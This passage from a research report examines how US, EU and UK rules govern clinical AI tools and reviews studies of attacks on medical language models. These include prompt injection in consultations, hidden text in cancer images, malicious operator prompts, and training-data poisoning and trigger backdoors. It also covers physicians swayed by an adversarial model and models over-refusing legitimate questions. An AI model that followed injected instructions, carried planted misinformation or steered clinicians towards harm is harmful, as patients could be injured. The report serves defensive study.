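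| Treatment adviser for doctors | Unclear | Exempt if doctors can review its sources and have time to do so |
| Patient chatbot | A device if its maker intends it to give medical recommendations | General-purpose chatbots are currently outside FDA oversight |
| Agent that places orders | Probably a device if it chooses the order | It only enters orders that a doctor has already decided on |

An AI scribe turns a conversation into a note, which is mainly clerical work. The FDA has said that documentation agents might not count as device functions, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy. A manipulated scribe could still omit an allergy from the note.

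The FDA's guidance is more direct about summarisers, listing "patient data reports and summaries" among the functions that can qualify for the exemption. The summariser in the referral case is therefore probably exempt. If so, its vendor has no duty under section 524B to fix the weakness, even though a hidden line could double a patient's warfarin dose. A summariser could still contain a device function, for example if it also analysed hourly oxygen readings and warned staff that a patient was deteriorating.

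An AI tool that lists treatment options and shows its sources resembles the exempt cancer tool. But a general tool answers whatever doctors ask, and some will ask about a stroke in progress. The vendor can state that the product isn't for emergencies, but it is unclear whether the FDA would accept that statement if doctors routinely ignored it.

The exemption doesn't cover software that gives recommendations to patients. The FDA says such software is a device, although it doesn't enforce the device requirements for some low-risk products. In January 2026, the agency also widened its separate policy on wellness products, which can display measurements such as blood pressure but must not guide specific clinical action. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, said its generative AI feature for personalised wellness advice needed no premarket submission, MedTech Dive reported.

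General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT currently fall outside the FDA's oversight. If two chatbots gave a patient the same advice to stop an anticoagulant, only the one sold for medical use would be a device.

The exemption excludes software intended to replace or direct a clinician's judgment, so an agent that chooses and places an order is probably a device. However, some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. Doctronic's claim to be practising medicine raises the same issue.

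### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper concerns how the agency might evaluate generative AI tools that are devices. It doesn't settle which tools are devices, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out. The FDA says on its web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper is not guidance and doesn't address whether the agency would need new legal powers.

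The FDA proposes to rate each software function on two scales. The first measures how independently the software acts and has four levels: giving information without directing the user, directing the user towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The second measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

Innolitics reports that in the FDA's examples, advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low and advice about adjusting basal insulin ranks high. Telling users to talk to their doctor doesn't make an output less directive. Functions for patients may rank higher because patients can't check the output.

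*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. As software becomes more independent, human oversight decreases, and a wrong output is more likely to cause harm. The same is true of a manipulated output. But neither axis measures how easily an attacker can cause the wrong output, so a summariser that processes letters from strangers would get the same rating as one that processes only the hospital's own notes.

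The FDA drew on the way doctors qualify when it described how products could be evaluated before sale. Manufacturers would first run standardised tests, called benchmarks, on the finished product. Innolitics lists ten elements that these could cover, including when to escalate a case, how to calculate doses and how performance varies between groups of patients. Manufacturers would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, which might involve past cases, actors playing patients, or a "shadow" trial in which the software runs without affecting care. Only some products would need a prospective clinical study.

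### What the paper covers on manipulation

Under the element on "scope maintenance and boundary adherence", testers would try adversarial prompts, prompt injection, emotional manipulation and long conversations that drift off topic. A product could also fail by refusing too many legitimate requests. Including prompt injection is an improvement on the FDA's January 2025 draft, which omitted it from the list of AI threats.

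However, a test of scope would catch some attacks much better than others. A chatbot that recommends methamphetamine has clearly gone outside its scope. But the summariser in the referral case is supposed to state the patient's warfarin dose, so it could pass the test while reporting the attacker's dose instead.

None of the ten elements in Innolitics' list specifically covers poisoned training data or a poisoned library. The robustness element includes repeated runs, rephrased questions and reordered inputs, all of which occur without an attacker.

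Fixed benchmarks are also better suited to accidental errors than to deliberate attacks. Manufacturers would set the tests, scoring and acceptance criteria in advance, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). But attackers can adapt, and Sakib and colleagues' defence was much weaker once attackers could rewrite the injected passage. A useful benchmark would therefore have to let testers revise their attacks after seeing the model's answers.

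The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. After sale, manufacturers might repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and check whether performance had declined. Innolitics strongly supports this trade, arguing that monitoring catches failures no study could predict. It sells services to manufacturers, and they would save money before launch. Lenz says the device centre has been reluctant to make similar trades in practice.

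Manipulation makes the tradeoff look risky. A clinician who reviews a small sample of summaries would probably miss a single letter that someone had tampered with. Monitoring would work better against a poisoned library that affected many patients.

Many vendors build on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company trained. The FDA suggests that the developers of these models could voluntarily submit confidential master files, which device manufacturers could cite with permission. The files might describe where the training data came from, what guardrails the model has, whether audit logs are available and how the developer will announce updates.

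That information would help fill a gap in the software bill of materials, which doesn't have to cover training data. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such details. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), a master file would not authorise the model, and device manufacturers would still have to show that their own products were safe and effective.

The agency proposes no separate framework for AI agents. It suggests testing whether they plan within safe limits, recognise errors in their tools and stop for human approval before taking irreversible actions.

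Manufacturers may wait a long time for firm rules. Taylor reports that draft guidance on generative AI is among the FDA's top priorities for fiscal 2027. But Covington notes that after its first discussion paper in 2019, the agency took years to publish key guidance on AI devices.

### What the commenters disagree about

One dispute among the more than 500 comments is over who should be responsible for safety and performance. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible, because they see the companies as best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Pennic (2026) reports in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* that the telehealth group ATA Action also wants manufacturers held accountable, and that it asks for joint federal and state test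 programmes and for plans that let the FDA approve future updates in advance.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, puts more weight on human review. It wants the risk rating to reflect whether a qualified person reviews an output before anyone acts on it. This is reasonable for errors that a reviewer can see. But a doctor has no practical way to check for a hidden instruction, and the vendor could still get a lower risk rating because a doctor reviews the output.

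The Chamber also opposes assuming by default that tools for patients are riskier. It argues that information to discuss at a later appointment is much less dangerous than advice to change a drug immediately. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

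The Chamber prefers testing products on specific tasks to judging their general "competency", a term it thinks could imply human-like ability. It wants clear criteria for placing products on the two axes, and wants the FDA to decide whether a function is a device before rating its risk. Vendors of summarisers and advisers would benefit most from knowing whether their products' functions count as devices.

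### Whether the FDA has authorised a generative AI device

In September 2026, the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none enabled by generative AI. But Innolitics reports that the FDA cleared a language model tool from the company UpDoc on 23 December 2025. Innolitics describes the product as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, with a clinician supervising.

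The two accounts may be based on different definitions. In a 2024 paper, the FDA used the term "GenAI-enabled device" for products in which generative AI is "integral". The health department might not count a product whose clinical decisions follow fixed rules.

Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* identifies another product, Unpacked, as apparently the first generative AI device doing substantial clinical work on the US market. The FDA has therefore probably authorised at least one device that uses a language model, despite the department's statement. Unpacked's software checks each patient message before the model receives it and each reply before the patient hears it. Both products use controls outside the model, as supporters of the design view recommend.

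Even if both count, they are a tiny share of the clinical language models in use. Most US hospitals already use generative AI, and almost none of the products they use are FDA-authorised. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Section 524B is strong, but it currently applies to very few of these tools.

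### How the EU and UK decide

Like US law, the EU's Medical Device Regulation treats software as a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment of disease. EU guidance excludes software that only stores or transmits data or performs simple searches. The EU has no equivalent of the US exemption for software whose advice a doctor can independently review.

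Software that advises on treatment and is exempt in the United States would therefore usually be a device in the EU. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into a class that requires assessment by an outside body, so the AI Act's requirement to resist manipulation will also apply to it from August 2028. Software that summarises patient records is harder to classify, because its maker may present it either as a way to find information in the record or as a basis for treatment decisions.

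Great Britain has its own device regulations, which are based on older EU directives. Under these too, whether a tool is a device depends on its intended purpose. In 2025 guidance on scribes, NHS England said that plain transcription was probably not a device function but that summarisation by generative AI probably was. A scribe could therefore be a device in England but unregulated by the FDA. England's clinical safety standards for health IT apply whether or not a scribe is a device.

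At a conference in Boston in October 2026, US and UK regulators discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

### What other US laws cover

The security requirements for medical devices probably don't apply to most AI scribes and summarisers in US hospitals, to general-purpose chatbots, or to advisory tools that qualify for the exemption. Other laws protect patients from some of the consequences of manipulation.

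HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires hospitals and the contractors that handle patient data for them to protect the data's confidentiality, integrity and availability. This applies whether or not the software is a device, and a hospital could cover the threat of hidden instructions in the risk analysis the law requires. But HIPAA's notification rules concern data that is improperly accessed, used or disclosed, so a wrong dose in a summary might not trigger them if nobody's information leaked. HIPAA also generally doesn't apply when patients type their symptoms into a consumer chatbot.

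The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could pursue a company that advertised protection against manipulation and didn't provide it. That gives vendors a reason to be careful about their claims, but it doesn't set a deadline for fixing a newly found weakness.

California requires health facilities to label AI-generated messages to patients about clinical information, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. The label may make a patient more cautious, but it won't reveal that someone altered a dose. Utah's agreement with Doctronic imposes much more specific controls, but only on that company.

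None of these laws clearly requires the vendor of an exempt summariser to look for ways attackers could inject instructions, warn every customer and distribute a fix by a set date. A hospital that wants those protections would have to negotiate them in its contract.

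## Do successful attacks amount to clinical danger?

A hospital negotiating such a contract would want to know how often an attack could seriously hurt a patient. Most experiments instead report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a model does what the attacker wants. This rate counts recommending ginseng for high blood pressure the same as recommending thalidomide to a pregnant woman.

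### Injected advice in simulated consultations

Lee and colleagues got small commercial models to give unsafe advice in 94% of attacks. They wrote 12 clinical scenarios and ran each one on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, three times with an attack and three times without, for a total of 216 dialogues. In each dialogue, a simulated patient described a problem and asked for treatment, and the model gave its main recommendation in the fourth of six turns. The patient then asked about safety and follow-up. In the attacks, a program added text to the patient's last message before the recommendation.

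The program tied the added text to the patient's details when promoting something with weak but real evidence, such as red ginseng. For the most dangerous recommendations, it added fake meta-analyses or guideline extracts attributed to reputable sources.

The models gave unsafe advice in 102 of 108 attacked dialogues, compared with 4 of 108 without an attack. The manipulated advice persisted in 75 of the attacked dialogues two turns after the main recommendation. GPT-4o mini and Gemini gave unsafe advice in every attacked dialogue, while Claude 3 Haiku did so in 30 of 36 and refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts.

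Five of the 12 scenarios promoted red ginseng. All 45 ginseng attacks succeeded, making up 44% of all successful attacks. Clinicians on the team rated ginseng moderately harmful for patients with diabetes or high blood pressure, because it could delay proper treatment, and highly harmful for patients with cancer or active bleeding. Other scenarios are more alarming, such as one that promoted meperidine, an opioid, for a patient taking an antidepressant that can make it lethal.

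The paper also gives success rates by level of harm, but the attack counts behind them don't match its list of scenarios. It lists five scenarios at the highest level, which should produce 45 attacks, but reports 36. The totals don't depend on this classification, so they are safer to use.

In October 2025, the team repeated the thalidomide scenario on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were then leading models. The attack succeeded in 14 of 15 runs, and the models gave no unsafe advice in the control runs. In the one failed attack, Claude began to follow the injected text and then corrected itself. Fifteen runs of a single scenario are too few to give a precise success rate, but they show that an attacker could get these models to recommend a drug well known to cause birth defects.

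### What the attacker had to control

In those 15 runs, code in the patient's browser added hidden instructions to the first message before it reached the model. A real attacker would have to get a malicious extension onto the patient's computer, or compromise a plug-in or other software between the patient and the model. This is possible but much harder than sending a hospital a letter.

An attacker with that much access would also have little need to manipulate the model. An extension that can rewrite a patient's question can often rewrite the answer on the screen too, and even a model that resisted all manipulation could not prevent that.

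The position of the injected text also matters. The models received it as part of the user's own message, and developers train models to follow user messages. In the referral case, the hidden line is in a document that the doctor has asked the model to summarise. Lee and colleagues' results therefore apply more directly to a compromised patient chatbot than to a hospital summariser.

### A measure of harm

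The Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark (*MPIB*; Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) tests direct attacks, which put the attacker's text in the user's question, and indirect attacks, which put it in a retrieved document such as a forged guideline update. A language model then rates the potential harm of each answer from 0 (safe) to 4 (critical or catastrophic). Level 2 means the answer could mislead someone, and level 3 means it could cause serious harm.

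From these grades the team calculates a Clinical Harm Event Rate:

CHERₖ = (1 / |D|) × Σᵢ 1[severity(yᵢ) ≥ k]

D is the set of attacks, yᵢ is the model's answer to attack i, and the bracketed term equals 1 if the answer's severity is at least k and 0 otherwise. When k is 3, the formula gives the share of attacks that produced a seriously harmful answer.

The benchmark also reports an "attack success rate", the share of answers graded level 2 or above. This rate depends on how harmful the answers were, whereas the term usually refers to how often the model did what the attacker wanted. Both rates use the same scale, so the gap between them is the share of answers graded exactly 2.

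The table shows results for six of the models without any added defence. Each model faced 67 direct and 64 indirect attacks.

| Model | Direct, level 2 or above | Direct, level 3 or above | Indirect, level 2 or above | Indirect, level 3 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 79.1% | 68.7% | 59.4% | 1.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 77.6% | 65.7% | 53.1% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.0% | 86.6% | 59.4% | 37.5% |
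| Meditron-70B | 97.0% | 94.0% | 81.2% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not reported | 62.7% | 40.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not reported | 70.1% | 54.7% | 0.0% |

Indirect attacks succeeded equally often against Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, in 38 of 64 answers. But only 1 of Qwen's answers was seriously harmful, compared with 24 of Llama's. A hospital that compared the two models by attack success rate alone would have considered them equally safe. Meditron, a model trained specifically for medicine, did worse than either.

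Indirect attacks, the kind in the referral case, produced far fewer serious answers than direct ones, but the position of the attack text may not be the only reason. About 93% of the benchmark's direct attacks concern emergency triage, while 94% of the indirect ones concern guidelines or research evidence. Telling someone with stroke symptoms to stay at home is dangerous almost by definition, but overstating a trial's results may not be. The benchmark has no indirect attacks on triage questions, so its results cannot be used to separate the effect of position from the effect of topic.

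Lee, Jang and Choi also argue that a defence can change one rate without a matching change in the other. In their example, a filter for retrieved documents raised one model's success rate from 64.1% to 65.6% and lowered its serious-harm rate from 21.9% to 18.8%. These changes amount to one more answer at level 2 or above and two fewer at level 3 or above, which could easily be chance. The comparison between Qwen and Llama is much better evidence that the two measures diverge.

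### How much depends on the judge

The severity grades come from a language model, Qwen-2.5-72B, and some of the results depend heavily on that choice. In the full experiment, the scoring software couldn't read over a quarter of Qwen's judgments on attacks, and the benchmark counts every answer with an unreadable judgment as seriously harmful. This rule is cautious, but it inflates some of the figures. For Llama-3.1-70B under direct attack, the published numbers imply that Qwen graded 23 of the 67 answers as serious and gave no readable grade for another 35, which make up most of the 86.6% counted as seriously harmful in the table.

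The indirect results for Llama hold up better, since only 2 of its 24 serious answers lacked a readable grade.

The team also had two other models judge the answers to direct attacks. Counting only readable grades, Llama's serious-harm rate was 72% with the original judge, 21% with the second and zero with the third. The table's rates for direct attacks are therefore poor estimates of danger to patients. Under indirect attack, the ranking of the tested models was similar to the original judge's with one alternative judge (a correlation of 0.86) but much less so with another (0.46).

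Two physicians independently graded 300 answers and agreed 97% of the time on whether an answer was serious. This suggests that physicians can apply the scale consistently, but it doesn't show that they would agree with the model that graded the other answers.

Level 2 is hard to interpret for the newer models. The judge classified 52 of GPT-5.5's 64 answers to indirect attacks as refusals and 26 of the 64 as level 2 or above, so at least 14 were both. An answer that refuses a dangerous request and still contains something misleading is flawed, but few people would call the attack successful.

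Refusing legitimate questions can also do harm. Meditron-7B, a smaller version of Meditron, wrongly refused 38% of ordinary clinical questions, compared with 3% for Qwen-2.5-72B. *CARES* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than 18,000 medical prompts, found that many leading models of its time were both vulnerable to jailbreaks that subtly reworded harmful requests and prone to refusing safe questions with unusual phrasing. A vendor could reduce a model's attack success rate by making it refuse more often, but some patients would then go without advice they needed.

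### Hidden text in medical images

Some attacks need no access to the user's messages. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) hid instructions in images of cancer, telling the model to describe the organ but say that it looked healthy. They used 18 cases with confirmed and visually obvious malignant lesions, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photographs and microscope slides.

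| Model | Lesions missed without injected text | Lesions missed with injected text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The team placed the text in the prompt, in the image or in an earlier image. Faint or tiny text that a person would probably overlook worked about as well as large, clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint text was less effective on the Claude models.

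This attack requires more realistic access than the thalidomide test did. Hospitals routinely receive scans from outside imaging centres, sometimes on an unprotected disc, so an attacker could alter a file before it arrived. The doctored letter in the referral case arrives in much the same way.

These results are easier to interpret than a general success rate because a missed cancer is clearly serious. However, even without an attack, the models missed between 17% and 41% of obvious cancers when asked only to describe the image. No hospital should have relied on these general-purpose models to read scans in the first place. The experiment shows that hidden text can change what a model reports about an image, but not how often this would happen with a product designed and tested for radiology.

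### Attackers who write the operator's instructions

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker even more control in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*. They asked models for recommendations based on real hospital notes, first with a normal prompt and then with a malicious one in its place. GPT-4o recommended vaccination for 88% of patients with the normal prompt and 6% with the malicious one. The share for whom it recommended dangerous drug combinations rose from 1% to 61%, and the share for whom it recommended an MRI scan rose from 30% to 94%.

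The consequences of these three failures differ greatly. A dangerous drug combination could kill someone within days, while an unnecessary MRI mostly wastes money and time, although it can lead to further tests.

An attacker who can replace the whole prompt is in effect the operator, and would have to work for the vendor or the hospital or break into their systems. Developers train models to prioritize the operator's instructions, so the vaccination result is partly a sign that the model was working as intended. The drug result is more worrying, because ideally a medical model would have limits that no operator could switch off.

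### Influence without hidden instructions

Ordinary-looking text can also change a model's advice. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled advertisement raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. Since the models often chose that drug without the advertisement, it may have been a reasonable option in many of the cases. The advertisement's influence would amount to harm only where another drug was clearly better.

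False statements in a patient's record are closer to the referral case. In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* (2026), Eyal Klang, who co-led a large study of how models handle medical misinformation, says a fabricated recommendation in a discharge note "can be repeated as if it were standard care". He thinks the models respond more to how a claim is worded than to whether it is correct. If so, a false warfarin dose written in normal clinical language might work better in the referral letter than a hidden instruction.

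### Unsafe orders and safety reminders

In *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, another group at New York's Mount Sinai hospital system (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 20 models would obey openly unsafe orders. The models made multiple-choice decisions, each with two safe options and two unsafe ones. In one case, the chart called for blood tests and a follow-up visit within a week, but someone told the model to skip them to reduce workload. Other orders were to ignore an allergy alert or to proceed without consent.

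Some prompts added social pressure, such as a command from a superior or an assurance that someone else would take responsibility. Some also included a brief reminder to "verify or escalate rather than proceed" if a choice conflicted with policy or patient safety. Across all cases, the reminder reduced unsafe choices from 16.6% to 10.1%.

| Cases | Unsafe choices without a reminder | Unsafe choices with a reminder |
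|---|---|---|
| Invented by the researchers | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| Based on real discharge recommendations | 46.6% | 24.5% |
| All | 16.6% | 10.1% |

The overall rates depend on the mix of cases. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports more than 10 million answers, but they came from only 601 cases, 100 of them from real records. If those 100 cases and the other 501 were given equal weight as groups, the same answers would give rates of about 29% without the reminder and 16% with it.

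Social pressure made little difference. Without a reminder, the models chose an unsafe option in 16.0% of cases when a superior gave the order and in 14.3% when nobody applied pressure.

Nordqvist reports that 19 of the 20 models improved with the reminder. When the researchers asked a model the same question ten times, all ten answers fell into the same category in about 80% of cases. A tester who sees a model decline an unsafe order once can't assume it will decline again.

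The reminder is easy to add and seems worthwhile, but it addresses a different problem from hidden text. It prompts the model to notice when an order conflicts with the patient's safety, and a false dose in a letter may present no visible conflict. In Sakib and colleagues' tests, a warning about injected text did not help Llama. The paper also counts unsafe choices rather than injuries. An ignored allergy alert could be fatal, but a cancelled blood test may turn out not to matter.

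### Poisoned training data

An attacker can poison a model's training data without access to any prompt, for example during fine-tuning, when a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on clean or poisoned examples of medical advice. The clean version recommended dangerous drug combinations for 0.5% of patients, and the poisoned version for 60%. They found that the attack needed a substantial number of poisoned examples and succeeded more often as their share of the fine-tuning data grew. A hospital or vendor that checked where its examples came from would have a reasonable chance of stopping it.

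The much larger datasets that developers use for initial training are harder to check. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of training text. They replaced 0.001% of the tokens with medical misinformation, and models trained on the altered data were more likely to produce harmful medical statements. In a dataset of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens, or roughly the length of ten novels.

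An attacker could publish the material on ordinary websites and wait for a developer to collect it. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the study's senior researcher works, describes how invisible web code could hide fake articles from human readers but not from the programs that gather training text. One of the fake articles supported brain surgery without anaesthesia.

The effect was smaller than the attention to the 0.001% figure might suggest. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful completions rose by 4.8% in tests using prompts designed to elicit harm. An increase of this size could still affect many people if a popular model answered millions of medical questions, but it is far less than the near-total control that Lee and colleagues achieved by injecting text into a conversation.

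The amount of poison an attacker needs may also be better described as a number of documents than as a percentage of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

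If this pattern continues, adding clean data gives less protection than researchers assumed, because an attacker needs about the same number of documents however large the dataset is. But the result may not carry over to false medical beliefs. An obscure trigger phrase appears almost nowhere in the clean data, so nothing there contradicts the backdoor. Thousands of accurate pages on warfarin can counteract a false claim about the drug, and a larger dataset contains more of them.

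Souly and colleagues chose gibberish output because it is easy to measure during training. Anyone would notice it, so it is less dangerous than a plausible wrong dose. In related experiments, they trained a model to respond to a trigger by switching from English to German and, through fine-tuning, by complying with harmful requests. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, but the rate varied with how they planted it. Their largest model is small by current standards.

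### Why standard tests missed the damage

Alber and colleagues' poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks. These benchmarks are mostly exam questions from all of medicine, whereas poisoning can affect a very narrow topic. If an attacker corrupts everything a model has learned about one drug, and 1% of the questions concern that drug, the model's score falls by at most one percentage point. The standard error in Yang and colleagues' tests on exam questions was about 1.1 points, so a fall of that size would look like chance.

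A backdoor is even harder to find this way, because the trigger phrase is unlikely to appear in any of the questions.

Yang and colleagues' results show that benchmark scores can reveal little about whether a model has been poisoned. The GPT-4o version that recommended dangerous drug combinations scored 80.2% on one set of exam questions, against 80.8% for its clean counterpart. On a test of research questions, its score was 61.2% against 67.7%, a larger drop than the "minimal" effect the paper describes. But the version poisoned to order unnecessary scans scored 2.7 points higher on that test than its clean counterpart. A hospital would have no clean copy of the model for comparison, so neither result would give it a reason for suspicion.

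Testers would have caught these particular models by giving them patient notes and counting the dangerous combinations they recommended. This works only if testers guess which harm to look for, and it would still miss a backdoor whose trigger they don't know. The poisoned models' parameters contained unusually large values, a possible sign of tampering, but a hospital can't inspect the parameters of a model that runs on a vendor's servers.

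### Whether newer models resist better

The newest model in these injection experiments is GPT-5.5. Lee, Jang and Choi tested it and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro in July 2026 as a limited check. Developers have since released stronger models, so none of the rates above describes the leading models of December 2026.

The older results don't show a steady improvement that could be extrapolated to newer models. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was no more robust than GPT-4, and that Llama 3.3 was easier to manipulate than Llama 2. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts, but the much more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended it in four out of five runs of a refined attack. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a seriously harmful answer in 64 indirect attacks, though the true rate of such answers on similar attacks could still be as high as about 5%.

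Developers report safety tests of new models in documents called system cards. A high score for resisting injected text would be encouraging, but a test using web pages or computer code wouldn't measure how often a doctored letter changes a dose. A hospital would need results for the exact product it plans to use, tested on clinical documents with the vendor's prompt and safeguards in place. It would also need to repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model.

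### From a laboratory rate to a patient

For a manipulated document to injure a patient, several things have to happen:

1. Someone creates the document and gets it into the hospital's records or library.
2. The software passes it to the model.
3. The model produces a harmful output.
4. A clinician, a patient or another program acts on the output.
5. The action injures the patient.

Most of the experiments measure only the third step. In the Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark, for example, every indirect attack begins with the poisoned document already in the model's input. The team did test three search tools, and all of them consistently ranked such a document in the top three. But each search covered only ten documents, and a hospital's library could hold thousands.

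The first step is the hardest to estimate. If ten doctored letters reached a hospital each year and the software passed all of them to the model, a model with a serious-harm rate of 37.5% would produce about four dangerous summaries a year. A model with a rate of 1.6% would produce roughly one every six years. If nobody sent such letters, neither model would produce any. Laboratory tests can't measure how often these letters would arrive, which is why the FDA recommends judging security risks by exploitability.

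A low success rate can also understate the danger, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1.6% chance of success, someone who sent 50 different letters would have about a 55% chance that at least one worked. Laboratory tests can also understate the danger when they use invented cases. In Omar and colleagues' experiment, models made unsafe choices far more often in cases based on real records than in invented ones.

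The fourth step depends on people as well as software. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that tested whether physicians notice and resist a model that steers them towards harmful decisions.

Laboratory results are enough to show that a product is vulnerable, even though they can't be used to predict how many of a hospital's patients will be hurt. A single repeatable attack on a summariser reveals a flaw for its manufacturer to fix, however often the attack succeeds. Hospitals can also use laboratory results to choose between products, provided that the tests grade the severity of the harm and use the same judge.

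### Whether anyone has attacked real patients

None of these experiments involved treating a patient. Mindgard's test of Doctronic's chatbot came closer to real use, because the service was open to the public, but nobody reported an injury.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, includes an article on manipulated medical advice, Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026). The article reports on Lee and colleagues' simulated consultations, not a real attack.

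Neither the experiments nor that article documents a case of an attacker hurting a patient by manipulating a clinical language model. This is only weak evidence that no such attack has occurred, since a hospital could easily have recorded one as a model hallucination.

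## Does a clinician's review stop a manipulated recommendation?

A manipulated recommendation usually has to get past a clinician before it can hurt a patient. Congress exempted some decision support software from the medical device rules on the assumption that doctors can review each recommendation for themselves, and many hospital policies require a person to approve what an AI suggests. But in an experiment published in October 2026, physicians made a harmful decision about half the time when a model steered them towards one.

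### Automation bias

Aviation researchers first described automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, and others later documented it in clinical decision support, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission. A doctor who orders the doubled warfarin dose from the referral case, despite having the correct medication list, commits an error of commission. If the manipulated summary leaves out an allergy and the doctor doesn't think to ask about it, that is an error of omission. Omissions are probably harder to catch because the summary contains no false statement to question.

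A conventional alert, such as a warning that a dose is too high, makes one claim that the doctor can check or dismiss. A language model can present a false claim alongside accurate details about the patient, a plausible explanation and references. A doctor who checks two of the details and finds them correct may reasonably trust the rest. The 2026 review says fluent language plausibly makes automation bias worse, but it found no studies that tested this directly.

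Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) come close to such a test in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles with an AI's help. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation written by a language model. Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 14.6 percentage points without an explanation and by 21.1 points with the written one. Primary care physicians, who did a harder task, didn't show this pattern.

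References can mislead doctors too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After answering, the physicians saw a language model's answer and the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported the model's answer and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

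In 48 decisions, however, the physician had been right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions when none of the citations seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't control which answers looked well supported, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. An attacker who poisoned a retrieval library might mislead even more doctors, because the planted passage really would support the false answer.

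### Physicians working with an adversarial model

In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit and colleagues tested deliberate manipulation. They recruited 225 physicians with expertise in neurocritical care (the intensive care of patients with serious brain and nerve conditions) from 42 countries and eight clinical disciplines. Each physician made diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases with help from a conversational model.

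Every physician used the same model in two conditions without knowing it. The model had instructions to steer them towards correct options in the aligned condition and harmful ones in the adversarial condition. An expert consensus had established which options were correct and which were harmful.

| Outcome | Aligned model | Adversarial model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions at targeted points | 2% | 49% |
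| Correct decisions at targeted points | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

The percentages come from 2,485 decision points that the model targeted. After statistical adjustment, the difference in harmful decisions was 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51). The remaining decisions were neither correct nor among the harmful targets. More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected.

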